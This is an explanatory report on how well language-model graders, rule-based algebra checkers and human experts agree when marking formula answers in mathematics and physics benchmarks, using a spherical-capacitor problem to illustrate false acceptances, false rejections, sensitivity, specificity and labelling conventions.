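# Agreement between language-model graders and human annotators on symbolic mathematics and physics answers, and how to measure it

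## The grading task and the terms used to describe it

Benchmarks in mathematics and physics are fixed sets of problems, each with a stored answer, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model writes out a solution ending in its own answer, and a grader decides whether that answer matches the stored one. A few lines of code can grade whole numbers or multiple-choice letters. Many newer benchmarks require formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, so research groups often use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as the grader. To show that the LLM's grades, and therefore the benchmark's published scores, can be trusted, they have human experts grade a sample of the same answers and report how often the experts and the LLM agree.

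### One problem and four answers

*PHYSICS* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects problems from PhD qualifying exams in physics. In one problem, a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, is made of two concentric conducting spheres with radii a and b. One insulating material fills half of the gap between them, and another fills the other half. Their permittivities, ε₁ and ε₂, express how much each material raises the charge held at a given voltage. The task is to find the capacitance C, the charge held per volt.

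A spherical capacitor with a single material throughout has capacitance 4πε·ab/(b − a). Each half therefore contributes 2πε·ab/(b − a), and because the two halves share the same conductors, their capacitances add:

C = 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a)

The reference answer is the answer stored with the problem and treated as correct for grading. A response is the whole text that a model or a student gives to the problem, including the final answer. Suppose three responses end in the following formulas.

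| Answer | Formula | Relation to the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a) | – |
| Equivalent | 2π(ε₁ + ε₂)/(1/a − 1/b) | Equal for all radii and materials |
| Wrong | 4π(ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(b − a) | Always twice as large |
| Disputed | (ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(2(b − a)) | Smaller by a factor of 4π as written, but the same capacitance in Gaussian units |

One line of algebra confirms the equivalent formula, since 1/a − 1/b equals (b − a)/(ab). The wrong formula comes from an easy mistake, adding two full spheres when the problem has two halves. The error shows when ε₁ = ε₂ = ε, because the formula then gives 8πε·ab/(b − a), double the textbook value.

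The last formula is harder to mark. In Gaussian units, an older system still common in theoretical physics, permittivity is a pure number, capacitance has the dimension of a length, and the spherical capacitor formula has no factor of 4π. Replacing each ε in the reference answer with ε/4π gives exactly the disputed formula. The answer is therefore correct in Gaussian units, but a reader who assumes SI units, the modern international system, will think it is wrong by a factor of about 12.6.

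The grading instructions that Feng and colleagues wrote for their LLM settle all three cases. An algebraically rearranged answer is correct, one with a different factor is wrong, and one in another convention is correct only if the response states the convention and the answer then matches the reference exactly. The disputed formula therefore earns credit only if the response mentions Gaussian units. Without these rules, one physicist marking by hand could reasonably credit the bare formula, while another could refuse it even with the label because the course used SI units throughout. Algebra could not resolve their disagreement, because they would be applying different standards.

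### From string matching to language models

The simplest automatic grader compares two answers as strings of characters. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) grades answers to competition problems this way, and standardizes their format to make the comparison workable. The final answer goes inside a box command in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, so that a program can find it. The stored answers follow formatting conventions, such as writing polynomials in order of decreasing degree, and the comparison ignores spaces and allows a missing unit or a different order of factors. These rules don't convert 1/a − 1/b into (b − a)/(ab), so this method would reject the equivalent capacitor formula.

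Designers of online homework had a stronger test much earlier. *Computer Algebra Based Assessment of Mathematics Online* (Naismith and Sangwin, 2004) describes a marking procedure that uses a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas symbolically. The system subtracts the teacher's expression from the student's and simplifies the result as far as it can. If the result is zero, the two expressions are equivalent. In the capacitor example, subtracting the reference answer from the equivalent formula gives zero, while subtracting it from the wrong formula gives the reference answer itself. By 2004, a system named AIM had already been marking students' work with computer algebra for some years.

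A grader has to decide whether an answer is equal to the reference and whether it is the kind of answer the problem calls for. *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2009) distinguishes mathematically correct answers from pedagogically correct ones, using the derivative of sin² 2x as an example. A student who copies the question back as d(sin² 2x)/dx has written something equal to the right answer but scores zero. Similarly, "C = Q/V" is true of every capacitor but doesn't answer the capacitor problem.

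Researchers then began using computer algebra to evaluate AI. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which presents the model Minerva, includes grading code that normalises both answers, parses them with SymPy, an open-source algebra library, and accepts the response if the difference simplifies to zero. The code rejects any response it cannot parse. It also rejects an equation in place of an expression, so a model that wrote "C =" before the correct capacitor formula would get no credit. Programs that compare two answers by fixed rules, whether they compare strings or use algebra, are called rule-based checkers.

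Parsing causes much of the trouble with rule-based checkers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), one of the pairs SymPy fails to match is −4ni and −4in, which are equal but differ in the order of the symbols and in whether the imaginary unit i is set in upright type. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty in *Omni-MATH* with olympiad problems, whose final answers came in too many formats for fixed rules. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the problem, the reference answer and the solution from the model being tested, and asked whether the solution was consistent with the reference.

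An LLM grader is a language model that reads a response, usually along with the reference answer, and gives a verdict or a mark. Papers also call it a judge or a model-based verifier. "Judge" is the broader term. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any use of LLMs to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by set rules, criteria or preferences. Much of the literature on LLM judges is about deciding which of two essays or chatbot replies is better, where no reference answer exists, so its findings may not apply to grading formulas.

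A hybrid grader combines the two approaches: a rule-based checker runs first, and an LLM grades the answers that the checker rejects or cannot handle. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses the LLM only on answers that a SymPy-based check has marked wrong, and prompts it to judge whether a competent mathematician would accept the answer as having the same mathematical content. Such a second stage can correct mistaken rejections but not mistaken acceptances, because it never checks the answers that the first stage accepted. The original version of the benchmark by Feng and colleagues also used a hybrid, with SymPy first and GPT-4o when SymPy failed. Their 2026 revision dropped the algebra stage and has one LLM give a separate verdict on every reference answer.

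### The human label

For some answers, a language-model grader can be checked without human annotators. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of examination questions, checks its LLM grader against exact matching on the items whose answers are whole numbers. Formulas require more judgement. Even a program that does algebra without mistakes can't settle whether to give credit for an unevaluated derivative or an unlabelled answer in Gaussian units. That depends on what competent people in the field would accept, and the direct way to find out is to ask them.

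Gu and colleagues describe expert assessment as the gold standard for thoroughness, but also as costly, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. A benchmark run can produce tens of thousands of responses, too many for experts to mark in full. Researchers therefore have experts mark a sample, run the LLM grader on the same sample, and let the grader mark the rest alone.

The human label is the verdict or mark against which researchers compare the grader. It may come from one annotator, or from several whose disagreements are settled by a further review, called adjudication. Adjudication works best when the reviewer does not know who gave which verdict. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) define a model's true accuracy as the share of its responses that humans judge correct. They assume that human disagreement is either absent or resolved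 by a protocol fixed in advance. This assumption makes the statistics tractable, but "true" in their formulas therefore means "true according to the human label". Most of the rates that follow are also defined relative to that label.

### The two-by-two table

When both the grader and the annotators give right-or-wrong verdicts, each answer falls into one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented sample of 100 answers.

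| | Human label: right | Human label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | 57 (correct acceptance) | 4 (false acceptance) | 61 |
| **Grader rejects** | 3 (false rejection) | 36 (correct rejection) | 39 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A false acceptance occurs when the grader accepts an answer that a human annotator marked wrong, such as the capacitor formula with 4π. A false rejection occurs when the grader rejects an answer that the annotator marked correct, such as the formula with 1/a − 1/b. How the grader's verdict on the disputed formula is classified depends on the annotator. If the grader accepts the formula, that is a false acceptance when the annotator marked it wrong, but a correct acceptance when a more lenient annotator marked it correct.

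Three rates come from the columns:

- Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, here 57/60, or 95%. Machine-learning papers often call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, here 36/40, or 90%.
- Prevalence is the share of answers in the sample that are right by the human label, here 60%.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the grader, while prevalence describes the sample. In a random sample of a single model's responses, prevalence estimates that model's true accuracy. A benchmark would publish the share of answers the grader accepts, which is 61% in the table. This is within a point of the true 60% even though the grader misjudged seven answers, because the four wrong answers it accepted nearly cancel the three correct answers it rejected. A roughly accurate score is therefore poor evidence that the individual verdicts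 are correct.

The table's rows show that 57 of the 61 answers the grader accepted were right, or about 93%. Machine-learning papers call this rate precision. It changes with prevalence even if the grader's behavior doesn't change, because a weaker model supplies more wrong answers that the grader might accept.

The figure that papers report most often is observed agreement, the share of answers on which the two sides give the same verdict. In the table it is (57 + 36)/100, or 93%. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common right and wrong answers are:

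observed agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With the numbers above, observed agreement is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.93. When most responses are correct, high agreement can hide a grader's failure to detect errors. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that accepts everything, with sensitivity 1 and specificity 0. Its observed agreement equals the prevalence. On the responses of a model that solves 95% of the problems, this grader would agree with the experts 95% of the time without detecting a single error. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A later section discusses its strengths and difficulties.

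The table also depends on what counts as one answer. A physics problem with parts (a), (b) and (c) adds three entries if the grader judges each part separately and one if it judges the problem as a whole. If annotators give marks for individual steps of a derivation, four cells are not enough, and the comparison needs other statistics.

### Agreement, correctness and consistency

Even when observed agreement is high, the claims that a grader is accurate and that it is dependable each need separate evidence.

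Agreement is the match between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it exact match and define it as the proportion of items on which the two coincide. Correctness depends on the mathematics and the physics, such as whether the response gives the right capacitance. Whenever the human label is wrong, a verdict that agrees with it is also wrong. If a typing error had put 4π in place of 2π in the stored reference answer, an annotator who marks by the reference would accept the response with 4π and reject the one with 2π. So would the LLM grader of Feng and colleagues, which is prompted to treat the reference answers as "precise and authoritative" and not to solve the problem itself. The grader and the annotator would agree on both responses, and both verdicts would be wrong. Conversely, a grader that correctly accepts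 the form with 1/a − 1/b is marked as wrong if the annotator missed the algebra.

A grader is consistent if it returns the same verdict when given the same input again. An LLM samples its output from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same response can produce different verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls this property repeated-trial reliability and defines it for a fixed judge under nominally identical conditions. Measuring consistency is cheap because it requires no human labels. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), each LLM scores every response three times with the same instructions, and exact consistency is the percentage of responses that receive three identical scores. The paper compares the scores with human ratings separately.

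A grader's stability has to be considered separately from its agreement with human annotators, because a grader can be perfectly stable and still useless. For example, a grader that rejected every response would always give the same verdict. Norman and colleagues treat stability as necessary but not sufficient for a good judge. Their example is a judge that compares two responses and always prefers whichever comes first. It scores perfectly on stability when repeated on the same input, whatever the responses contain.

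Instability limits a grader's average agreement with human labels. If a grader accepts the equivalent capacitor formula on one run and rejects it on the next, only one of the two verdicts can match a fixed human label. Repeating the run or taking a majority vote over many runs can reduce errors of this kind, but not errors the grader makes every time, such as always rejecting a properly labelled Gaussian answer. Those can be detected only by comparing the grader's verdict with a correct verdict from another source.

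## How automatic graders decide whether two answers are equivalent

A grader's systematic errors come from its method. A rule-based checker compares two formulas without the context of the problem, so it misses anything that depends on that context. An LLM grader has the context but can get the algebra wrong. Many benchmarks run both kinds of grader in sequence, and the errors of the combination follow from those of each grader.

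### The steps of a rule-based checker

A rule-based checker first has to find the final answer in the response, usually by taking the contents of LaTeX's `\boxed` command. *UGPhysics* (2025), a benchmark of 5,520 undergraduate physics problems in English and Chinese, asks models to write the unit outside the box. If a response boxes an intermediate result or has no box, the checker compares the wrong text or has nothing to compare, even if the physics is correct.

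The second step is parsing, which turns the LaTeX into a structure of sums, products and powers that a program can calculate with. LaTeX specifies how a formula looks on the page, and formulas that look the same can have different meanings. In the capacitor formula, a parser has to treat ab as a times b rather than as a single two-letter variable. The letter e may be the base of natural logarithms or the charge of the electron, and f(x + 1) may be a function or a product. A wrong choice produces a different formula, which makes the result unreliable even if the comparison itself is correct.

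In the third step, the program subtracts one formula from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. For polynomials this always works, because multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives a standard form, and two polynomials are equal exactly when their standard forms match. Cross-multiplying reduces fractions of polynomials, such as the capacitor formulas, to the same case. Formulas with roots, exponentials and trigonometric functions are harder. For example, √(5 + 2√6) equals √2 + √3, as squaring both confirms, but a program can simplify their difference to zero only if it has a method for nested roots.

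No program can decide equivalence for every pair of answers. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all real x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, which can be nested. Most benchmark answers are far simpler than the expressions in the proof, and the theorem doesn't rule out settling any particular pair. But it does mean that every checker needs a point at which it gives up. If the difference between two answers has not simplified to zero by then, either the answers differ or the program missed the simplification. A checker that rejects the response in both cases will reject some correct answers.

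Another way to compare two formulas is to substitute numbers for the variables. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, use this method to catch mistakes while a language model is still writing its solution. Their program picks out equations from the text, has SymPy evaluate both sides at sampled values, and compares the results within a tolerance. They took the procedure from ASyMOB, a symbolic mathematics benchmark that uses it to grade final answers. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time and has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, SymPy cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. A benchmark grader could send answers with either of the last two outcomes to a person or an LLM instead of marking them wrong.

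Elimelech and colleagues point out that "holds" means numerical agreement, not proof. A clear mismatch at one permitted value shows that two formulas differ, but even many matches only make equality more likely. For polynomials the evidence builds quickly, because two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points. Other formulas can differ yet stay close over a whole range. Newton's kinetic energy, ½mv², and the relativistic expression (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), differ by less than one part in a million when v is below a thousandth of the speed of light c. A checker that sampled only such speeds, with a tolerance of one part in a million, would treat the two formulas as equivalent.

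The choice of sample values also matters when a formula behaves differently in different parts of its domain. For example, √(x²) equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. Suppose a problem asks for the electric potential along the x-axis due to a point charge q at the origin. The correct answer is q/(4πε₀√(x²)), and a response with x in place of √(x²) has the wrong sign for every negative x. Positive samples are convenient because they keep most roots and logarithms real, but a checker that uses only those samples accepts this response. If x were the distance from the charge, which is never negative, the two formulas would be equivalent and the checker would be right to accept it.

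Symbolic simplification can also reject a correct answer. By default, SymPy allows a variable to be any complex number, so it doesn't simplify √(x²) − x to zero unless x is declared positive. A checker with SymPy's default settings therefore treats √(x²) and x as different answers, even when x is a distance. Whether x can be negative depends on the problem statement, which a rule-based checker doesn't use.

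Inverse functions cause similar trouble because they have several branches. Infinitely many angles have the same tangent, but arctan returns only the one between −π/2 and π/2. As a result, arctan(1/x) equals π/2 − arctan x when x is positive, but the two differ by π when x is negative. If the formula gives the phase of a wave, an error of π reverses the wave's sign.

### How often the rules reject correct answers

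Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used open-source checkers on mathematics answers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets and collected responses from several models, which gave 8,000 graded examples. The main comparison uses responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained for long reasoning. The checker from the VERL training library relies mainly on string matching, while the Qwen-Math and Hugging Face checkers parse the LaTeX. The table shows each checker's recall, or sensitivity. The last column gives results from a separate test on general science questions, including physics and finance.

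| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

An answer that a rule-based checker accepts is almost certainly right. Huang and colleagues report precision above 99% on the mathematics datasets, though their detailed results include one exception, 98.8% for the Hugging Face checker on Skywork-OR1. They report an average recall of 86%, so the rules rejected 14% of the correct answers. That average and the lowest recall, 78% on Skywork-OR1, are for the string-matching checker. The two checkers that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93%, so parsing prevents about half of the false rejections. On the general science questions, even the best of the three checkers rejected 42% of the correct answers.

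Recall also fell as the responding models became stronger. The Hugging Face checker accepted 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, a clearly lower share than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve complex problems that weaker ones can't, and that the rules often misjudge the answers to those problems. Such a checker therefore rejects a larger share of a strong model's correct answers than of a weak model's, so a benchmark that uses it understates the gap between the two models.

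These rates all depend on labels from GPT-4o, which decided whether each response matched the reference answer. To check the labels, two classmates working from the same written instructions as GPT-4o independently graded 1,000 examples, 200 from each of the five datasets. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest, at 0.91, on Skywork-OR1 and the general science questions. This agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the instructions much as a person would, but weaker evidence that a physicist with stricter habits would give the same marks. The checkers' precision also remains slightly uncertain, because if GPT-4o mislabelled even 1% of the answers, its mistakes would be about as common as the false acceptances the study counted.

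In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, on a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. They kept about 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Two LLMs then regraded these, and the researchers counted a rejection as false only when both LLMs called the answer correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were false. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the LLMs on one.

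The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, and the share of all correct answers that the checker rejected could be much smaller. Data from Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. They tested random verdicts on the answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, and the precision of those verdicts averaged 0.17. Because the precision of a random verdict is the share of correct answers in the pool, about one in six of those rejections was a mistake.

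Xu and colleagues sorted the false rejections into seven classes. The examples below are theirs.

| Class | Reference answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting and syntax | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) |
| Mathematical notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
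| Sets and lists | (1, 2), (3, 4) | {(1, 2), (3, 4)} |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. Algebraic equivalence, the problem that computer algebra was designed to solve, was not among the top three, partly because Prime Verifier already recognizes many equivalent expressions and so rejected fewer of them. But the ranking also suggests that better handling of words and formats would recover more answers than a more powerful simplifier.

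Some of these pairs are not strictly equal. For example, 85.71 is a rounded value of 600/7, and an examiner who asked for an exact answer could fairly reject it. The same taxonomy also pairs x₁, x₂ with x¹, x², where many readers would take the superscripts for powers. The number of false rejections a study finds therefore depends partly on how lenient its labels are.

### How an LLM grader reaches a verdict

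An LLM grader's prompt normally contains the problem, the reference answer, the response or the final answer extracted from it, and instructions. In a typical example, Huang and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to review the question and the reference answer, compare the extracted answer with the reference, explain step by step whether the two have the same meaning, and finish with a score of 1 or 0. A short program then searches the output for the score and discards the explanation.

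A grader that also sees the problem can recognize equivalent answers that can't be matched from the formulas alone. In one example from *UGPhysics*, the reference answer is χ₀hν/kT and the response is χ₀(E₂ − E₁)/kT. They are equal because hν is the difference between the two energy levels in that problem. A computer algebra system given only the two formulas would treat hν and E₂ − E₁ as unrelated. In a simpler case from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer to a trigonometry problem is π/4 and the response is 45°. The rule-based checker rejected the response, but a small reasoning model accepted it, multiplying 45 by π/180 in its explanation.

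The prompt also states that GPT-4o need not answer the question itself, and the physics grader of Feng and colleagues has a similar instruction. Comparing two answers is usually much easier than solving the problem. Confirming that 1/a − 1/b equals (b − a)/(ab) takes one line, while solving the capacitor problem requires some physics. Benchmarks often include problems that the grader would get wrong, and if it worked out its own answer, it might make the same mistake as the response. In the capacitor problem, a grader that also added two full spheres would accept the formula with 4π. Relying on the reference answer holds every response to the same standard, but any error in the reference carries over into the verdicts.

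Small models can struggle even to compare two answers. On the MATH dataset, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted only 78% of the correct answers when it graded alone, while the Hugging Face checker accepted 95%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models overthinking simple cases, which they had already tried to reduce by leaving the problem out of the untrained graders' prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model that reasons more briefly, matched the checker's 95%. An LLM grader is therefore not always more lenient or more accurate than fixed rules.

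Some graders write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others give a label immediately. TinyV, the grader that Xu and colleagues trained, answers only "True" or "False". They tried a version that wrote an analysis first, but found it too slow for their main experiments. Longer outputs also make the verdict harder to extract. The program finds no verdict if the model reaches its length limit before writing the score, or ends with a sentence instead of a number. The benchmark's designers need a rule for these cases. If they count them as rejections, the grader's sensitivity falls even when its mathematics was right.

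The wording of the instructions also determines what counts as a correct answer. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* instructs its graders to lean towards "yes" when two answers seem to differ only by notation, a conventional normalization or "a harmless neutral factor". Under the rules of Feng and colleagues, a different factor is an error unless the response states a convention that explains it. The same model could therefore accept the unlabelled Gaussian capacitor formula under the first prompt and reject it under the second. A measured rate of agreement with human experts applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and may not hold when either changes.

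### Combining rules with an LLM

The rules rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones, so the usual hybrid grader accepts a response if either stage accepts it. Let f₁ be the share of wrong answers that the rule-based checker accepts, and f₂ the share that the LLM accepts. Out of all wrong answers, a share f₁ passes at the first stage. The remaining 1 − f₁ go to the LLM, and if the two stages make their errors independently, the LLM accepts a share f₂ of them. Adding the two gives

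combined false-acceptance rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂

With f₁ = 1% and f₂ = 5%, the combined rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. Similarly, if the stages accept shares s₁ and s₂ of right answers, the hybrid accepts s₁ + (1 − s₁)s₂, so sensitivities of 86% and 95% combine to 99.3%.

Adding the LLM can make the score more or less accurate, depending on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 hard problems right. With the rates above, the checker alone would accept 86 right answers and 9 wrong ones, for a score of 9.5%. The hybrid would accept about 99 right answers and 54 wrong ones, for a score of 15.3%. The true score is 10%, so adding the LLM makes the score much less accurate, even though it recovers almost every correct answer the checker rejected. On an easy benchmark, where most responses are right, adding the LLM would usually bring the score closer to the truth.

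Independence is a strong assumption. If one stage accepts every wrong answer that the other accepts, the combined rate is only the larger of f₁ and f₂. If the stages accept no wrong answers in common, it is f₁ + f₂. Researchers can avoid the assumption by measuring the LLM's rate only on answers that the checker has rejected, which makes the formula exact.

Huang and colleagues tested their LLM graders in this way. On Skywork-OR1, the Hugging Face checker accepted 87.7% of the correct answers, and general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for grading, accepted 84% of the correct answers the checker had rejected. The formula for right answers predicts a combined sensitivity of 98.0%, and the measured value was 97.6%. Precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%. Models without special training helped less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recovered an average of 59% of the wrongly rejected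 answers across the four mathematics datasets, which raised combined sensitivity by about three percentage points. Developers also use such graders to supply the reward when they train models, but a grader that is accurate on a fixed test set may not be reliable for this purpose.

*UGPhysics* uses a two-stage grader designed for physics, which combines rules with a language model. It cites a 12% error rate in the grading of physics problems on OlympiadBench, an earlier benchmark, as a reason for adding the second stage. The first stage applies a different rule to each type of answer. For numbers, it converts both answers to scientific notation, ignores the power of ten, and allows the leading factors to differ by up to 1%. For expressions and equations, it removes physical constants such as the speed of light and Planck's constant before comparing. If any answer to a problem fails this stage,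 GPT-4o receives the problem, both solutions and all the answers, and judges the answers together.

These rules prevent many false rejections. A time of 0.055 seconds and one of 55 milliseconds both have the leading factor 5.5, so they match even though the unit is outside the box. Removing constants helps with answers in natural units, where physicists set ħ or c equal to 1. But the rules can also accept wrong answers without passing them to the LLM. A response of 5.5 seconds has the same leading factor and would match, although it is a hundred times too large. The list of removed constants includes both h and ħ, which differ by a factor of 2π, so a response that gave the energy of a photon of frequency ν as ħν instead of hν would also match.

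The rules can also reject correct answers before the LLM checks them. The published algorithm immediately returns "false" if the response and the reference contain different numbers of answers. For example, the TinyV taxonomy includes the pair 1 ± √19 and 1 + √19, 1 − √19. A program that splits answers at commas finds one answer in the first and two in the second, so it would reject the match without calling GPT-4o.

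The researchers tested the whole procedure by labelling 100 randomly chosen examples by hand, and the hybrid grader agreed with their labels 98% of the time. This is encouraging, but 100 examples are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The sample may also contain few responses that are wrong by exactly a power of ten or a physical constant, so it provides little evidence about the two lenient rules. A separate sample of numerical answers that the first stage had accepted would test those rules more directly.

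The SageMath study used a stricter first stage, a SymPy check that accepted an answer only if its difference from the reference simplified to zero. In the larger second stage, three LLMs (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) graded each rejected answer separately and decided by majority vote. The researchers also inspected 30% of these cases and treated their own labels as correct.

The study graded 3,990 answers to research-level mathematics problems. SymPy accepted 39.2%, and the three LLMs overturned 30.8% of its rejections, adding 747 answers. Most of these were equivalent to the reference but written in a different form. The 747 answers make up about a third of all credited answers, and the share for individual models ranged from 23% to 44%. The researchers therefore warn against reading much into small differences between models, since these could come from the LLM review.

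They also report that SymPy alone gave the correct decision in 81.3% of cases, and conclude that a better symbolic checker could make the LLMs unnecessary. But they measured this figure against the hybrid's own final verdict, which includes everything that SymPy accepted. The comparison therefore can't detect false acceptances by SymPy, and it counts as correct every answer that the LLMs accepted when SymPy had not.

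The three LLMs were unanimous in 97.2% of their verdicts. If their errors were independent, this would mean each was wrong about 1% of the time. But three models that shared a mistaken convention would also be unanimous, and a majority vote would not correct the error.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, grade answers with a program rather than an LLM. They argue that the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer can affect an LLM grader's verdict, especially when the material is beyond the grader's ability. Their benchmark, CritPt, has 71 research-level physics challenges written by more than 50 physicists. The model being tested first solves the problem in ordinary text, then, in a second step, copies its final answer into a Python template supplied with the problem. The model therefore extracts and parses its own answer, and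 the grading program receives code with a known structure.

The program then grades each answer by its type. For numbers, it applies a tolerance set by the physicist who wrote the problem, or compares 12 significant digits if the result should be exact. For formulas, it tries SymPy's standard simplification and, if that isn't enough, routines written for that kind of expression. When a formula is too complicated or has too many equivalent forms, the model must return a Python function, which the program runs on test cases chosen by physicists. If an answer has several parts, all of them must match.

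This approach deals with several of the failures described above. The problems specify symbols, units and conventions, so an unlabelled answer in Gaussian units would be wrong. A physicist choosing the test cases can settle whether √(x²) and x are equivalent by including negative values of x when they make physical sense and leaving them out when x is a distance. In the benchmark's published example, on quantum error detection, the answer is a ratio of polynomials in the error rate p, and computer algebra can always determine whether two such ratios are equivalent.

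With this method, a model that solves the problem but fills in the template incorrectly gets no credit, so the score depends partly on skill with the format. The method also requires a lot of expert work. Writing and reviewing one challenge took more than 40 hours on average, although much of that time went into the physics rather than the grading. Physicists who wanted to grade an existing collection this way would have to specify the units, symbols and permitted values for each problem. For *UGPhysics*, whose problems come from exercise books, that would mean going back through thousands of problems to add details that the original authors left to the reader.

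## How human labels are made and how far experts agree with each other

A grader's measured error rates depend on the labels it is compared with, and research teams produce those labels in different ways. Huang and colleagues had two classmates check GPT-4o's labels, while *UGPhysics* used labels that its own researchers made for 100 answers. Human labels also contain error, because annotators can overlook an equivalent form or apply different standards. Researchers estimate this error by having a second person label the same answers and comparing the two sets of labels. The level of human–human agreement depends partly on who the annotators are and what they see while they work.

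### The annotators and what they see

Comparing two short answers takes less training than checking a derivation. For *xVerify* (2025), a model that checks final answers, six annotators with bachelor's degrees did most of the labelling, and two with master's degrees handled complex cases and resolved discrepancies. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators judged every step of solutions to difficult open-ended problems, referring to official solutions. Most of them had advanced degrees in mathematics. The labelling, with three rounds of review, took more than 500 hours.

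An advanced degree may not be enough to qualify someone to grade solutions to research-level problems. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects proof problems from research mathematicians and has each problem's author grade the models' solutions. When other mathematicians graded some of the same solutions, they sometimes marked one wrong because they didn't know that a result the model cited existed and applied. A majority vote could make this worse, because two graders unfamiliar with the result would outvote the author.

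Annotators of final answers usually see the reference answer, so any error in it affects their labels too. The annotators for *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset for finding errors in machine-generated mathematics problems, solve each question before judging it. This can expose a faulty question, but it takes longer and the annotators can make mistakes. A worked solution can clarify the reference answer. In the capacitor problem, a solution that starts from 4πε·ab/(b − a) shows that the reference answer is in SI units, which the problem and the final formula may not make clear.

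Annotators should not see the grader's verdict, because they may go along with it, especially if it comes with a fluent explanation. That would raise agreement without improving accuracy. Schmitt and colleagues also hide the names of the models, so that an annotator's opinion of a company can't affect the mark. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), the researchers fix the LLM grader's prompts and outputs before looking at any human label, so that they can't adjust the grader to fit the labels.

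### Written rules and the Gaussian answer

Suppose two physicists label the response (ε₁ + ε₂)ab/(2(b − a)). The response doesn't name a unit system, and no labelling rule covers the case. The first physicist works in Gaussian units and tests the formula on a capacitor with nothing between the spheres, where both permittivities equal 1. The formula gives ab/(b − a), the correct Gaussian capacitance, which is 2 centimetres for spheres with radii of 1 and 2 centimetres. The second physicist works in SI units, where the permittivity of empty space is ε₀, and gets ε₀ab/(b − a). For the same spheres this is about 0.18 picofarads, but the true value is 2.2 picofarads. The first physicist accepts the response and the second rejects it, although both checks are sound.

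If such responses made up 5% of a sample and the two physicists agreed on everything else, their observed agreement would be 95%, even though neither had made a mistake. A grader that gave the same verdicts as the first physicist would therefore agree with the second 95% of the time. A written rule such as that of Feng and colleagues would remove this disagreement, because both physicists would then reject these responses, but more careful marking would not.

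Writing a rule that covers every case is difficult. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) instructs its LLM grader to accept an answer only if it gives the requested quantity in the convention fixed by the problem. Unsimplified forms are acceptable, but m² is always wrong when the problem asks for m, even though one step would convert it. This rule doesn't settle whether the Gaussian response is correct if the capacitor problem doesn't fix a convention.

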